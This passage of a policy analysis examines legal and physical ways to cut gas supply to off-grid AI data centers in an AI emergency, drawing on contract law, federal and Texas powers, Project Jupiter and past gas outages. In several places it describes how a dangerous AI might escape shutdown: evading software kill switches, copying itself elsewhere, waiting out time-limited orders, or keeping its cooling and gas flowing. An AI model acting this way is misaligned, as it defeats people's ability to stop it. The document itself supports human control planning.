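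The owner's right is useful only if the owner recognizes the danger. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how AI companies are building ways to stop their own systems. At OpenAI, an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behavior, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. These tools act through software, which a capable AI might evade. A company's managers could also shut down its power plant without anyone's permission, though they would still owe fixed charges to the pipeline company and any power contractor. The legal difficulty arises when the owner refuses to stop or does not believe there is a reason to.

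### What the contracts allow

A site usually needs at least two gas contracts, one to buy the gas from a producer or trader and one to move it through a pipeline. The power contractor may sign both, in which case the pipeline company has no contract with the AI company whose computers depend on the gas it delivers.

Pipeline companies sell capacity mainly as *firm* or *interruptible* service. Federal rules define firm service as "not subject to a prior claim by another customer". Firm customers pay a monthly charge to reserve space, whether or not they use it. Interruptible service is cheaper because the pipeline company can withdraw it when firm customers need the space. An off-grid site with no stored fuel has a strong reason to buy firm service. An interruptible contract would make the site easier to cut off, but only when the line was full, and would not entitle the pipeline company to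 stop the gas out of distrust.

Contracts also excuse a company that cannot perform because of *force majeure*, an event outside its control such as a hurricane or an explosion. Fear of a customer's AI would not normally qualify. The standard North American contract for gas sales does count strikes and compliance with government orders as force majeure. A seller that stopped deliveries to comply with a government order would therefore owe no damages, but one that stopped on its own judgment would be in breach.

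Breaching a supply contract might cost a gas seller little. The standard contract makes the seller pay the extra cost of replacement gas but excludes the buyer's lost profits. At the illustrative price of $4 per thousand cubic feet, a one-gigawatt plant buys about $0.8 million of gas a day. If replacement gas cost twice as much, the seller would owe the difference, about $0.8 million a day, while the data center's revenue, on Thomas's estimate, would be about $27–33 million a day. But the seller has little leverage if the site can buy gas from someone else the next morning.

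Pipeline companies can also issue *operational flow orders* when pressure is at risk. These tell customers to keep the gas they take out in line with the gas they put in, and customers who disobey pay penalties. A data center that took far more gas than it had nominated could break such an order, and the pipeline company might then restrict its flow, regardless of what the AI was doing with the electricity.

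### Why interstate pipelines must keep serving

The Natural Gas Act of 1938 forbids interstate pipeline companies to give any customer an undue preference or disadvantage, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) requires them to offer transport on the same basis to everyone. Because the ban covers only "undue" differences in treatment, a company may, for example, demand a deposit from a customer with poor credit, who poses a different risk. It could argue that powering a dangerous AI is also a relevant difference, but that argument would be new, and FERC would judge it after the company had cut off the gas. If the company lost, it could face penalties of more than $1 million a day for each violation.

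Ending a service permanently is harder still. Section 7(b) of the act requires a pipeline company to get FERC's approval, after a hearing, before abandoning a service. FERC must find either that the gas supply is too depleted to justify continuing the service or that "public convenience or necessity" permits the change. The second ground is broad enough for FERC to consider the danger from an AI, but the hearing requirement makes this process poorly suited to an emergency.

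A pipeline company can usually stop service when a contract expires, because FERC has approved this in advance in its rules. But a long-term firm customer paying the full rate can often keep its capacity by matching the best competing offer. The Atlas contract on Williams's Transco pipeline runs for 13 years, so waiting for expiry would rarely help someone who wants to cut off the gas.

Producers are freer than interstate pipelines to refuse a customer. The Natural Gas Act does not cover production, and federal law imposes no general duty on a producer to sell to a particular buyer. A producer with doubts about a data center could decline to renew the data center's contract without giving a reason. This would matter most at a campus that relied on one producer's wells.

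Employees who act alone have the weakest legal position. In October 2016, climate activists closed valves on oil pipelines in four states. A North Dakota court sent one of them to prison, while a Minnesota judge acquitted others because prosecutors had not shown that they damaged the pipeline. A technician with a key and a duty to operate the valve would have a better defense than the activists, who were trespassing, but could still be fired and sued.

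### Federal emergency powers

An official order would remove much of this legal risk for companies and their staff. The main federal powers have different triggers:

| Power | Trigger | What officials could do | Could AI danger alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline safety law: PHMSA emergency order | An unsafe condition or practice that creates an imminent hazard at a pipeline | Restrict or stop the pipeline's operation | No |
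| Natural Gas Act, section 7(b): FERC | A pipeline company's request to end a service | Approve it after a hearing | Possibly, but slowly |
| Natural Gas Policy Act, sections 301–303: president | A severe gas shortage that threatens high-priority uses | Reallocate gas | No |
| Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act, section 404: president | A severe national energy shortage | Forbid power plants to burn gas | No |
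| Defense Production Act, section 101: president | A national defense need | Allocate gas and put some contracts ahead of others | Possibly, but untested |
| Clean Air Act, section 303: Environmental Protection Agency | Pollution that seriously endangers people or the environment | Order the polluter to stop, or ask a court to | No |

PHMSA can act fastest against a pipeline. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose restrictions without first holding a hearing, but only as far as the hazard requires. The hazard has to come from the pipeline. An AI that interfered with a pipeline's controls might create such a hazard, and PHMSA could then order the company to shut the line or run it by hand. PHMSA would have no grounds to act if the AI were dangerous in some other way and the lateral serving its site were sound.

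Under the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978, the president may declare an emergency only after finding that a severe shortage threatens homes, small businesses, or uses whose loss would endanger life, health or property, and after exhausting other options as far as practicable. The emergency lasts up to 120 days unless the president extends it. An order allocating gas during a shortage could take gas from a data center as a side effect, but the president could not use the law just to cut off a data center when there is no shortage.

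The Fuel Use Act, also from 1978, lets the president forbid power plants to use gas at all, but it too requires a national energy shortage, whose causes can include sabotage. An AI's conduct could therefore justify using this power only if it disrupted the country's energy supply.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 has the broadest wording. It lets the president allocate materials and services to promote the national defense, a term that covers protecting critical infrastructure. It also shields companies from damages when they obey an order. Congress has to renew these powers periodically. In early 2001, Presidents Clinton and Bush used them to make suppliers keep selling gas to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility close to bankruptcy. An order to *withhold* gas from one customer would do the opposite. The customer would surely challenge it, though the government could argue that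 the law allows both kinds of order.

A president who ordered a gas cutoff without a statute authorizing it would have a weak legal case. In 1952, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills, which he had justified by the need for steel in the Korean War. A court might be more sympathetic to an order cutting off gas to one data center for a few days, but the pipeline company would have to decide whether to obey before any court had ruled.

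### State powers and the Texas priority list

Many of the largest on-site plants are in Texas, where pipelines that carry only Texas gas within the state fall outside most of the Natural Gas Act. The Texas Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, oversees these lines. Its curtailment rule ranks customers when a gas utility cannot serve everyone with a firm contract. Homes, hospitals and other "human needs" customers come first, then power plants, then industrial users, and finally interruptible deliveries.

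An off-grid data center could argue that its plant belongs in the second group because it generates electricity. That would put an AI's power supply ahead of most factories. The commission can narrow the group in an emergency, as it did during the February 2021 freeze, when it included only power plants that served human needs customers. A private plant that powered only computers would not qualify. The list only determines who loses gas in a shortage, so the commission could not use it to single out one customer when gas was plentiful.

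Texas's general disaster law is broader. It lets the governor declare a disaster over an imminent threat of severe harm from any "man-made cause", and it lists a "cybersecurity event" as an example. This wording probably covers an AI attacking computer networks. After declaring a disaster, the governor may use or commandeer private property to cope with it, subject to compensation. That property would include a gas plant or a lateral. Other states' disaster laws have different definitions and powers.

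A state attorney general could also ask a judge for a temporary restraining order against the site's owner. The attorney general would need evidence of imminent harm that a judge could assess within hours or days, and evidence about an AI's intentions may not qualify.

Environmental agencies have the most direct authority over the generators themselves. A gas plant of this size needs an air permit, and an operator that breaks its terms can face fines or a court order to stop. The agency must base its case on emissions, so an official who used a minor permit violation to stop a dangerous AI would risk losing in court once the owner showed the real motive.

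### Electricity orders and Texas Senate Bill 6

Electricity law gives officials clearer powers over large customers, but these powers exist to protect the grid, and a site with its own generators can comply without switching off any computers. Texas's 2025 Senate Bill 6 covers customers that draw at least 75 MW from the grid. Those that connect after 2025 must have arrangements that let the grid's operators cut their supply when a shortage forces controlled blackouts. In an emergency, the grid operator, ERCOT, can also direct large sites with enough backup generation to run it or reduce their demand. ERCOT has described instructions that would give these sites 30 minutes to act.

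If ERCOT orders a grid-parallel data center with a full-sized gas plant to stop drawing power from the grid, the site can open its breaker, start any idle generators and keep running. That satisfies the order, but stopping the computers would also require cutting off the gas, which Senate Bill 6 gives ERCOT no power to do.

These orders do not apply to a site with no grid connection, because it has no grid supply for ERCOT to cut. A site that starts off-grid would become subject to them when it connects.

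Federal law has a similar gap. Under section 215A of the Federal Power Act, the president can declare a "grid security emergency" when a malicious electronic act threatens equipment essential to the grid. The energy secretary can then give orders to owners, operators and users of that equipment for up to 15 days at a time. A cyberattack by an AI could qualify as such an emergency, but the orders have to protect or restore the grid, and an isolated private plant is probably not part of it.

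### States that exempt private plants

Some states are removing checks on private power plants. In August 2026, South Carolina's utility regulators voted unanimously to let a $2.8 billion AI data center in Spartanburg County build and run a 457 MW gas plant without prior state permission, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Behind-the-Meter Wins* (2026). The plant would burn roughly 90–105 MMcf/d at full output. It still needs an air permit, because a utility commission cannot waive the Clean Air Act.

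A 2025 New Hampshire law frees off-grid electricity suppliers from most utility regulation. A West Virginia law passed the same year prevents local governments from using zoning or noise rules to restrict certain data centers and their private power systems.

Supporters of such exemptions usually argue that utility regulation exists to protect households from monopoly prices and unreliable service, and that a company supplying only itself has no households to overcharge. That is a reasonable argument about prices, but a permit is also the easiest way to impose conditions. A commission that had to approve each plant could require a named person with authority to shut it down, or a tested procedure for obeying an emergency order. Once a plant is exempt, the state would need a new law or another agency to impose those requirements.

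### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, in southern New Mexico, shows how much officials can do before a plant exists. The planned 2.5 GW campus is part of Stargate, the joint data center program of Oracle and OpenAI. States Newsroom's *NM environment officials will hold public hearing* reports that Doña Ana County officials backed $165 billion in bonds for the project in 2025. The developers first proposed two private gas plants. According to their permit applications, the plants might emit as much greenhouse gas as the state's two largest cities combined.

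The gas was to come through a new 17-mile pipeline called Green Chile. KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026) puts its cost at $60 million and its capacity at 400,000 dekatherms a day. A dekatherm is one million Btu, so the pipeline could deliver 400 billion Btu a day. A 2.5 GW plant running all day makes 60 million kilowatt-hours, so it would have about 6,700 Btu of gas for each kilowatt-hour. To run on that, it would have to turn 51% of the gas's energy into electricity, which is plausible for fuel cells and well above what most gas engines achieve. The campus would therefore need nearly all of the pipeline's capacity at full output.

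Several agencies had a say over different parts of the project, and they disagreed:

- **The state land commissioner refused the route.** In March 2026, Stephanie Garcia Richard denied the pipeline company access to state land for 0.6 miles of the 17. Garcia Richard refused again on July 14, citing greenhouse gas emissions and the strain on water and other natural resources, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard again denies request*.
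- **The federal land agency approved it.** In May, the Interior Department authorized the pipeline to cross 16 miles of public land after a 14-day environmental review, as the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline* describes.
- **The state environment department controlled the air permit.** In March, it agreed to hold a public hearing on the original gas plants, which moved its decision from April to July.

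The developers changed their design in April, before that decision. Oracle (2026) announced that Bloom Energy fuel cells would replace the gas turbines and diesel generators, cutting emissions and water use. The change required a new permit application and hearing. KSFR (2026) reported that the application documents described the fuel cells as also relying on "a robust natural gas pipeline system", so the dispute over 0.6 miles of state land still threatened the whole campus. According to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*, the second refusal could contribute to a delay of years.

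The commissioner's refusal may only delay the pipeline. In *PennEast v. New Jersey* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that a company that FERC, the federal energy regulator, has certified to build an interstate pipeline can take the land it needs, even from a state. If FERC certifies Green Chile, its owner could try to force a route across the state's land in return for compensation.

The courts became involved in August. New Energy Economy, a clean energy group, argued that the air permit hearing was premature because the pipeline did not yet have its own regulatory approvals. The New Mexico Supreme Court paused the hearing, which the department had planned to start on September 14. The developers then asked the court to let at least the written filings continue, warning that the department had to decide by November 23 and that a long pause could make this impossible (Bowling, 2026, *New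 Mexico's top court denies Project Jupiter request*). The justices unanimously refused on September 1.

The same court also suspended an emergency authorization to use a new well for construction water. *New Mexico Supreme Court Pauses Illegal Water Use for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026), a statement from the Center for Biological Diversity, which brought the case, says the order came late on a Sunday and required the water use to stop immediately. This part of the case is the closest to an emergency shutdown, because the judges halted water use that was already happening.

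Both victories were brief. *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026) reports that on September 17 the court unanimously lifted the stay on the air permit and denied the challenge. The permitting process could then resume, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026). The pause had lasted about four weeks.

The developers changed the design again in October, after the environment department asked technical questions. WebWire's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%* announced that the new version would cut permitted emissions by about 35%. Gentin (2026) reported in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* that work on the power plant still had not started because the developers were waiting for the permit.

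By the end of October, the timetable itself was in dispute. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called it unrealistic and reported that neither the department nor the hearing officer would make an official decision on it. In early November, the state and the developers together asked to postpone the hearing. *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) notes that the developers had not sought a delay before. The request put the November 23 deadline in serious doubt, while the finished buildings still had no power.

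### Blocking construction and stopping a running site

At Project Jupiter, every delay kept the computers off because the developers needed permission before they could generate power. Once a plant is running, delay usually helps its owner. A court that pauses a permit hearing does not stop generators that already have a permit, and an agency that wants to revoke a permit has to justify doing so while the generators keep running. Axios reports that xAI is using gas turbines at Colossus 2 despite a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, over the turbines at Colossus 1.

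The reasons for cutting off gas in an AI emergency would also be different. New Mexico's officials and judges considered water, emissions and the order of the proceedings, which are familiar subjects with established rules of evidence. None of them had to decide whether an AI was dangerous. An official making that decision in an emergency would have less law to rely on and much less time, and whether anyone would act soon enough is a separate problem.

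Permits might still be useful for AI safety because a state could refuse to let a plant start until its owner had shown that people could stop it.

### Proposals for new emergency powers

Some AI safety proposals would give governments explicit authority to cut power to a dangerous data center and extend that authority to private generators, backup power and fuel contracts. Otherwise, a site cut off from the grid would switch to its own gas supply. The proposals would also require large sites to disclose their backup supplies and which essential services run on their computers, so that officials would know beforehand what a shutdown would interrupt.

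Electricity companies already use parts of this approach for other purposes. Under its terms of service, Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, can make cryptocurrency miners cut their demand to 5% of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. A gas regulator could similarly require firm contracts with large AI sites to include an emergency stop.

Such a clause may not need to change much, because the standard sales contract already excuses a seller that obeys a government order. A new government power to stop the gas would therefore take effect without any rewriting. New wording would matter more if someone other than the government could call for the stop, such as an independent safety inspector whom the AI company had agreed to obey.

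California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to be able to shut them down promptly and to take into account the harm a shutdown might do to critical infrastructure. The bill dealt with developers' control over their models and would not have given officials any authority over fuel.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides responses into three classes, which offer a way to judge how severe an order should be. Class 0 responses disrupt at most a single data center. Class 1 includes shutting down groups of data centers or parts of the internet. Class 2 is a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power, which could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher reserves Class 2 for an imminent loss of human control and would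 require very strong verification and approval at the highest political level.

Closing a dedicated gas lateral stops only one campus, so it would belong near the bottom of this scale, though it would harm anyone using essential services hosted there. This is a reason to treat on-site gas as a separate case in emergency law. Officials could allow a faster decision, by someone less senior, to shut off a plant that serves only computers than to shut off a public power line or a main gas pipeline.

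Cutting off one gas supply would not stop an AI that had copied itself to other sites or another country, and a small model may not need a large plant. Developers might also move to states or countries with weaker rules. Gas regulators are not equipped to judge AI systems, so most proposals would have an AI safety or national security authority assess the danger and leave the energy agencies to carry out the order.

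A government could also abuse the power to cut off gas, citing a vague AI emergency to silence a critic's online service or punish a company out of favor. Disclosure rules could let officials monitor who uses AI and for what. Clear triggers, written evidence, protection for essential services, time limits and later court review would reduce these risks.

Time limits conflict with another part of Gruetzemacher's framework, which would keep measures against a hostile AI in place until experts had verified that the threat was gone. If an order expired after 15 days, power could be restored to an AI that had just waited. One compromise would be a short initial order that a judge could renew repeatedly, but only if the government produced better evidence each time.

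## What happened when gas supply was interrupted

People have stopped fuel supplies within minutes, by accident and on purpose, but restoring them has usually taken hours to weeks. Storms have stopped more gas than any error or walkout, and during those storms households lost heat and power long before the gas ran out. Two AI data centers reported outages in 2026, but there is no public evidence that a lack of gas caused either outage.

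### Texas, February 2021

A week of extreme cold cut Texas gas production almost in half, from 21.3 Bcf/d the week before to 11.8 Bcf/d on February 17, according to the EIA.

Staff from FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, published a joint report on the failure that November. They attributed about 43% of the lost gas production to freezing temperatures and other weather, which blocked wells and pipes with ice and made roads impassable. Another 21.5% was lost because wells, gathering systems and processing plants had no electricity. Some lost power when lines fell, and others when utilities cut off customers to save the grid, without knowing that some of those customers supplied gas to power plants. Most of the gas facilities the investigators surveyed had never registered as critical customers.

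Power plants failed on a similar scale. Across Texas and neighboring states, 1,045 generating units stopped, ran at reduced output or failed to start. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had an average of 34 GW of generation unavailable for more than two days, about half the state's highest winter demand up to then. Frozen equipment at the plants caused 44% of the failures, and fuel problems, mostly with gas, caused 31%.

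The worst moment came early on February 15, when the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 cycles per second for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, many more generators would have disconnected automatically, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. ERCOT's operators prevented this by ordering utilities to cut off customers, which removed up to 20 GW of demand. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and the state later counted 246 deaths.

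Recovery depended on field crews to thaw wells and repair equipment, and on utilities to reconnect gas facilities once somebody had identified them. The ordered blackouts lasted nearly three days.

An off-grid data center would not have been subject to ERCOT's blackout orders, but its fuel would still have come from a gas industry that needed grid electricity. Even at its lowest, Texas gas production would have been enough for about 60 one-gigawatt plants, though homes would have had priority.

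### The eastern United States, December 2022

Nearly two years later, another storm caused the largest deliberate power cuts in the history of the eastern US grid. FERC and NERC staff again investigated and found that gas production had fallen by 23% in the Marcellus field and 54% in the neighboring Utica field. Wells and other equipment froze, and icy roads kept crews from reaching them.

At the worst point, the eastern grid had lost 90.5 GW of generation to unplanned failures, about 13% of the capacity planners had expected for the winter. The losses built up over about a day as temperatures fell sharply. Mechanical and electrical faults caused 41% of the failures, frozen equipment 31% and fuel problems 24%. Grid operators in the Southeast cut off 5.4 GW of demand for hours rather than days.

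New York came close to a much longer emergency. Pressure fell in the pipelines that supply Con Edison, a utility with about 1.1 million gas customers in and around the city. Con Edison kept its network running partly by feeding in LNG from its own storage. The investigators warned that if the network had lost pressure, restoring gas to every building could have taken months.

In both storms, equipment problems caused more generating units to fail than a lack of fuel did. The same might be true of an off-grid plant, since its engines and turbines are exposed to the same weather as the wells. The storms also show one limit on an AI's ability to manage without people. Software could have identified every frozen well in Pennsylvania, but workers still had to drive to the wells on icy roads to thaw them.

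### The eastern United States and Texas, January 2026

By the next major storm, large data centers had become part of the emergency plan. *Power plant outages surge in Eastern US amid restricted gas supplies* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that PJM, the grid operator for 67 million people in the East and mid-Atlantic, had nearly 21 GW of generation out of service on January 25, equal to about 16% of that afternoon's demand. Cold weather and tight gas supplies contributed.

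Texas seems to have done better than in 2021. The Railroad Commission of Texas' *RRC Statement on Winter Weather Response* (2026) says the gas supply chain stayed stable throughout the storm. The commission regulates that industry and had an interest in a favorable account. But an improvement is plausible, because after the 2021 storm Texas passed laws requiring gas facilities to prepare for cold and to identify themselves to their electric utilities.

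Before the storm arrived, the federal government asked grid operators to make backup generators at data centers and other large sites available. Energy Secretary Chris Wright put the unused capacity at 35 GW nationwide (Bloomberg Government, *US Calls on Data Centers to Prepare Backup Power Ahead of Storm*, 2026). The Department of Energy then allowed data centers in PJM's area to run entirely on their own generators (Inside Climate News, *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*). In Texas, ERCOT's chairman Bill Flores said some data centers and cryptocurrency miners voluntarily used less power (Bloomberg Government, *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm*, 2026).

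This evidence mostly concerns sites that normally use the grid, so it shows little about how gas-powered campuses coped. It does show that many data centers can already run without the grid for a while, usually on diesel. Virginia normally limits its dirtiest backup generators to 500 hours of emergency running, about three weeks, but a typical site's stored diesel would run out much sooner.

### Taiwan, August 2017

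The fastest large failure began on the afternoon of August 15, 2017, while a contractor was replacing part of the control system at the metering station that supplied gas to Taiwan's Datan power plant. The workers had not first switched the station's valves to manual control. Two valves closed automatically, and gas stopped flowing for about two minutes.

All six of the plant's units shut down, removing about 4.4 GW from the grid. Two minutes was enough to stop them because the plant burned gas quickly and had little of it in the pipe beyond the valves. If the plant was 50% efficient, it burned about half a million cubic feet a minute. A kilometer of the 36-inch pipe in the earlier line-pack example would release roughly that much as its pressure fell from 60 to 40 bar, so each kilometer of pipe beyond the valves would have kept the plant running for only about a minute.

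The gas came back almost at once, but operators had to restart the units one after another. Meanwhile, the state power company, Taipower, rotated blackouts around the island. Around six million customers lost power at some point, and full service returned after about five hours. The economy minister resigned the same evening.

At an off-grid AI campus, closing a valve in the same position could stop the generators just as quickly, without blacking out any homes.

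### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Colonial's staff deliberately shut down their pipeline before they knew whether anything was wrong with it. The pipeline carries about 2.5 million barrels of gasoline, diesel and jet fuel a day from the Gulf Coast to the Northeast, roughly 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast.

Shortly before 5 a.m. on May 7, 2021, a control room employee at Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a company computer. Criminals had broken into the company's business network. Staff could not yet tell whether the intruders could also reach the systems that ran the pipeline, so a supervisor decided to halt it. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, later told Congress that employees began the shutdown at about 5:55 a.m. and had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipe by 6:10.

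The Colonial line carries liquid fuel, so no power plants tripped, but thousands of filling stations ran out as drivers rushed to fill their tanks. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Before restarting the line, the company had more than 50 people walk and drive the route, inspecting about 5,000 miles of pipeline a day. Meanwhile, staff ran some sections by hand. The main restart began on May 12, and service was back to normal about three days later. Federal and state officials relaxed trucking, shipping and fuel rules so that other suppliers could replace some of the lost supply.

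PHMSA later proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million. It alleged, among other things, that Colonial had made the disruption worse by not planning adequately for shutting down and restarting the pipeline manually.

Of these cases, Colonial is the closest precedent for workers stopping a fuel supply because they no longer trusted a computer system. They acted within about an hour, on incomplete evidence, and accepted the risk of a false alarm. However, they were protecting their own employer's equipment, and their managers supported them. A gas controller who cut off a customer's data center would be acting against the customer's wishes and possibly in breach of the pipeline's legal duty to serve. Colonial also rushed to restart. If closing a main gas line left millions of people short of fuel, the pressure to reopen it might be hard to resist, even before anyone had dealt with the AI.

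### Russia's gas cutoffs, 2009 and 2022

Governments and state companies have also cut off gas to put pressure on buyers. On January 1, 2009, the Russian state company Gazprom stopped supplying gas for Ukraine's own use during a dispute over prices and debts. The pipelines across Ukraine also carried gas to the rest of Europe, and by January 7 that flow had stopped completely. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the stoppage. Europe lost about 300 million cubic meters a day, or 10.6 Bcf/d, enough to fuel more than 50 one-gigawatt power plants.

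The loss lasted almost two weeks, until Russia and Ukraine signed new contracts and gas began to flow again on January 20. How much people suffered depended largely on what their countries had prepared:

- **Ukraine** had large underground stores in the west of the country. Its pipeline staff reversed the usual direction of flow to carry that gas to cities in the east.
- **Germany and other western countries** drew on storage and bought more gas from Norway and through other Russian pipelines.
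- **Bulgaria** got nearly all its gas from Russia through a single route and had little in storage. Homes lost heating in midwinter, and factories closed.

The second cutoff was larger and slower. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it demanded payment in rubles, and in April Gazprom stopped supplying Poland and Bulgaria when they refused. It cut off other buyers over the following weeks. Gazprom then reduced deliveries through Nord Stream 1, its main pipeline to Germany, to 40% of capacity in June and 20% in July, and stopped them around the end of August. Russian pipeline deliveries to the European Union fell by about 80 billion cubic meters in 2022, according to the IEA.

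Buyers replaced much of this gas with LNG from the United States and elsewhere. The IEA estimated that gas demand in the European Union also fell by 13%, partly because of mild weather and partly because factories cut production. Germany built its first LNG import terminal in under a year. Bulgaria coped much better than in 2009 because it could now receive LNG through Greece. Poland had an LNG terminal and a new pipeline from Norway about to open.

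The substitutes were expensive. European gas prices briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour of fuel in August 2022, when a euro was worth about a dollar. At that price, a one-gigawatt plant with good engines would spend about $18 million a day on gas. On Thomas's estimate, an AI data center's revenue would still cover that. Many European factories could not afford such prices, and governments spent heavily to protect households.

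Russia's cutoffs also show that a buyer with other options needs time to use them. European countries had months to arrange new supplies in 2022. A campus with one pipeline lateral would have about an hour, and LNG at a distant port would not help unless there were another route to the site.

### An off-grid data center in Virginia, July 2026

Axios reported that an off-grid data center in Virginia lost power from its on-site turbines for about 24 hours in July 2026. The site was almost certainly Vantage Data Centers' VA2 in Sterling. Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution* reports that Vantage ran VA2's backup generators for almost 24 hours on July 16 and 17 after what the company called a "power failure."

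Public accounts do not establish whether the gas supply or the plant's own equipment failed, though nobody has blamed the cooling system. The Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (2026) lists eight gas turbines at the site. Eight turbines are very unlikely to break down separately on the same day, so if all of them stopped, the cause was probably shared. A loss of gas pressure could have stopped them all, but so could a fault in the controls or switchgear.

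The site's generating capacity is 132 MW, of which the computers can use 96 MW, according to Cleanview's *Vantage VA2*. Its 40 emergency diesel generators can together supply 110 MW, enough for all the computers and some of the cooling. They apparently kept the site going until the turbines were running again. At full output they would burn about 20 tanker loads of diesel a day, so a longer outage would have required regular deliveries.

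Neighbors endured the generators' noise and fumes while wildfire smoke was already making the air dangerous. When one complained, Michael Rolband, the director of the state environment department, replied that the department had no authority to stop the generators during such an emergency. A county supervisor promised to look for ways to regulate them. The exchange was about air pollution, but an official who wanted to shut down the computers by cutting off the gas could face the same obstacle, because the diesel generators would start and the emergency rules would allow them to keep running.

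### Abilene, winter 2025–26

The outages at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, lasted longer, but they are weaker evidence about gas supply. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reports that winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling and took several buildings offline for days. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites reporting by The Information that problems with both power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time. Neither account mentions a gas shortage.

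Abilene is connected to the grid, although Axios discussed the outages as a setback for off-grid data centers. Its developer, Crusoe, writes in *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* that the campus draws mainly on grid power and that the gas turbines will ultimately serve as backup. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* used satellite images to estimate that Crusoe finished the first 360 MW of turbines only in January 2026, so they may not have been available for part of that winter.

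The amount of computing lost is also uncertain. The first phase was about 200 MW, and only two buildings were fully operating in March, so the outages probably affected no more than that. Oracle, which leases the campus, called media coverage of Abilene "false and incorrect", but its statements mainly disputed reports of delays and a canceled expansion. There is no public account of how staff repaired the cooling.

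Chips that lose their cooling have to shut down within minutes to avoid damage, however much gas is available. Cutting off the cooling is therefore another way for people to stop the computers, and an AI would have to maintain the cooling system to keep them running.

### How often AI power plants fail

These two sites are probably not the only ones with problems. Fortune quotes a person involved in financing data centers who said that some AI sites had uptime closer to 80%, which would mean about 73 days a year out of service. This estimate comes from one anonymous person and covers outages from all causes, including equipment failures unrelated to gas. Microsoft requires 99.999% reliability from Chevron's planned plant in West Texas, or about five minutes of lost power a year. The developers have delayed the plant's first delivery of power from 2027 to 2028 to allow more engineering time.

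Companies publish little data on how reliable their on-site power is. *Dark Gigawatts*, an analysis by the infrastructure-risk firm Occam Edge, examined 12 projects that rely mainly on on-site power. Only one published enough data to check how much spare generation it had. Occam Edge argues that the lack of reported failures is weak evidence of reliability, because most of the projects have barely started and operators rarely disclose lost output.

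A single fault can black out other isolated power systems too. Occam Edge describes two incidents on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, which has no connection to a larger grid, where having fast backup ready mattered more than the size of the failure. In January 2024 the utility lost the generation at one station, and the whole island lost power. About two years earlier, it had lost a plant supplying 60% of its power, but batteries elsewhere responded within 50 milliseconds and less than 4% of customers' demand went unserved.

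AI training can also tolerate short interruptions, because training programs save their progress regularly and resume from the last saved point. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, nearly all from ordinary hardware and software faults. Automatic recovery still kept useful training time above 90%. Cutting the power to a site therefore pauses an AI's work there without erasing it, so the power has to stay off for as long as the danger lasts.

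### Stopping and recovering

| Case | How fast the supply stopped | How long recovery took |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2017 | About 2 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | About 15 minutes | 5 days to restart, about 8 to return to normal |
| Virginia data center, 2026 | Not public | About 24 hours, with diesel as a substitute |
| Texas, 2021 | Several days | Nearly 3 days of ordered blackouts |
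| Russia and Ukraine, 2009 | 1 week | About 2 weeks after the full stop |
| Russia and Europe, 2022 | About 4 months | Buyers found substitutes over the following year |

In the quickest interruptions, a handful of people at a valve station or in a control room stopped the gas. Restoring the supply took far more people, including plant operators, inspection crews and, in 2009, two governments. This favors anyone trying to keep an AI switched off, because the AI would need many of those people to cooperate, or robots that could do their work, to get its gas back.

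The broad interruptions were much less useful as a form of control, because they affected homes and factories first and left plenty of gas for buyers who could pay. Buyers with storage, diesel or a second supply route coped best, and AI developers are now paying for all three.

None of these cases tested whether people could keep a supply closed while a capable opponent tried to reopen it. Taipower, Colonial and the Texas utilities all wanted to restore service as soon as they safely could. Gazprom held out longest, but it only had to refuse to sell and never had to stop its customers from reopening a valve.

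## Gas supply and the electricity grid compared

For the same amount of power, gas supply employs fewer than half as many people as the electricity grid. An off-grid gas campus could probably run for longer than the grid if everyone stopped work. But the campus has none of the grid's other sources of power, so it depends much more on the few people along its one gas route.

### How many people each system employs

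The Department of Energy's *2026 United States Energy & Employment Report* (2026), based on an annual survey of energy employers, counts 1,492,000 US jobs in moving and storing energy in 2025. That total combines gas, electricity and oil, but published growth figures give a rough split. According to the Department of Energy's *President Trump’s Energy Dominance Agenda is Delivering for American Energy Workers* (2026), gas transmission and distribution gained 12,500 jobs, or 5%, which implies a total of about 260,000. Electricity transmission and distribution gained 17,900, or 2%, which implies about 900,000, although the 2% is rounded, so the total could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.2 million.

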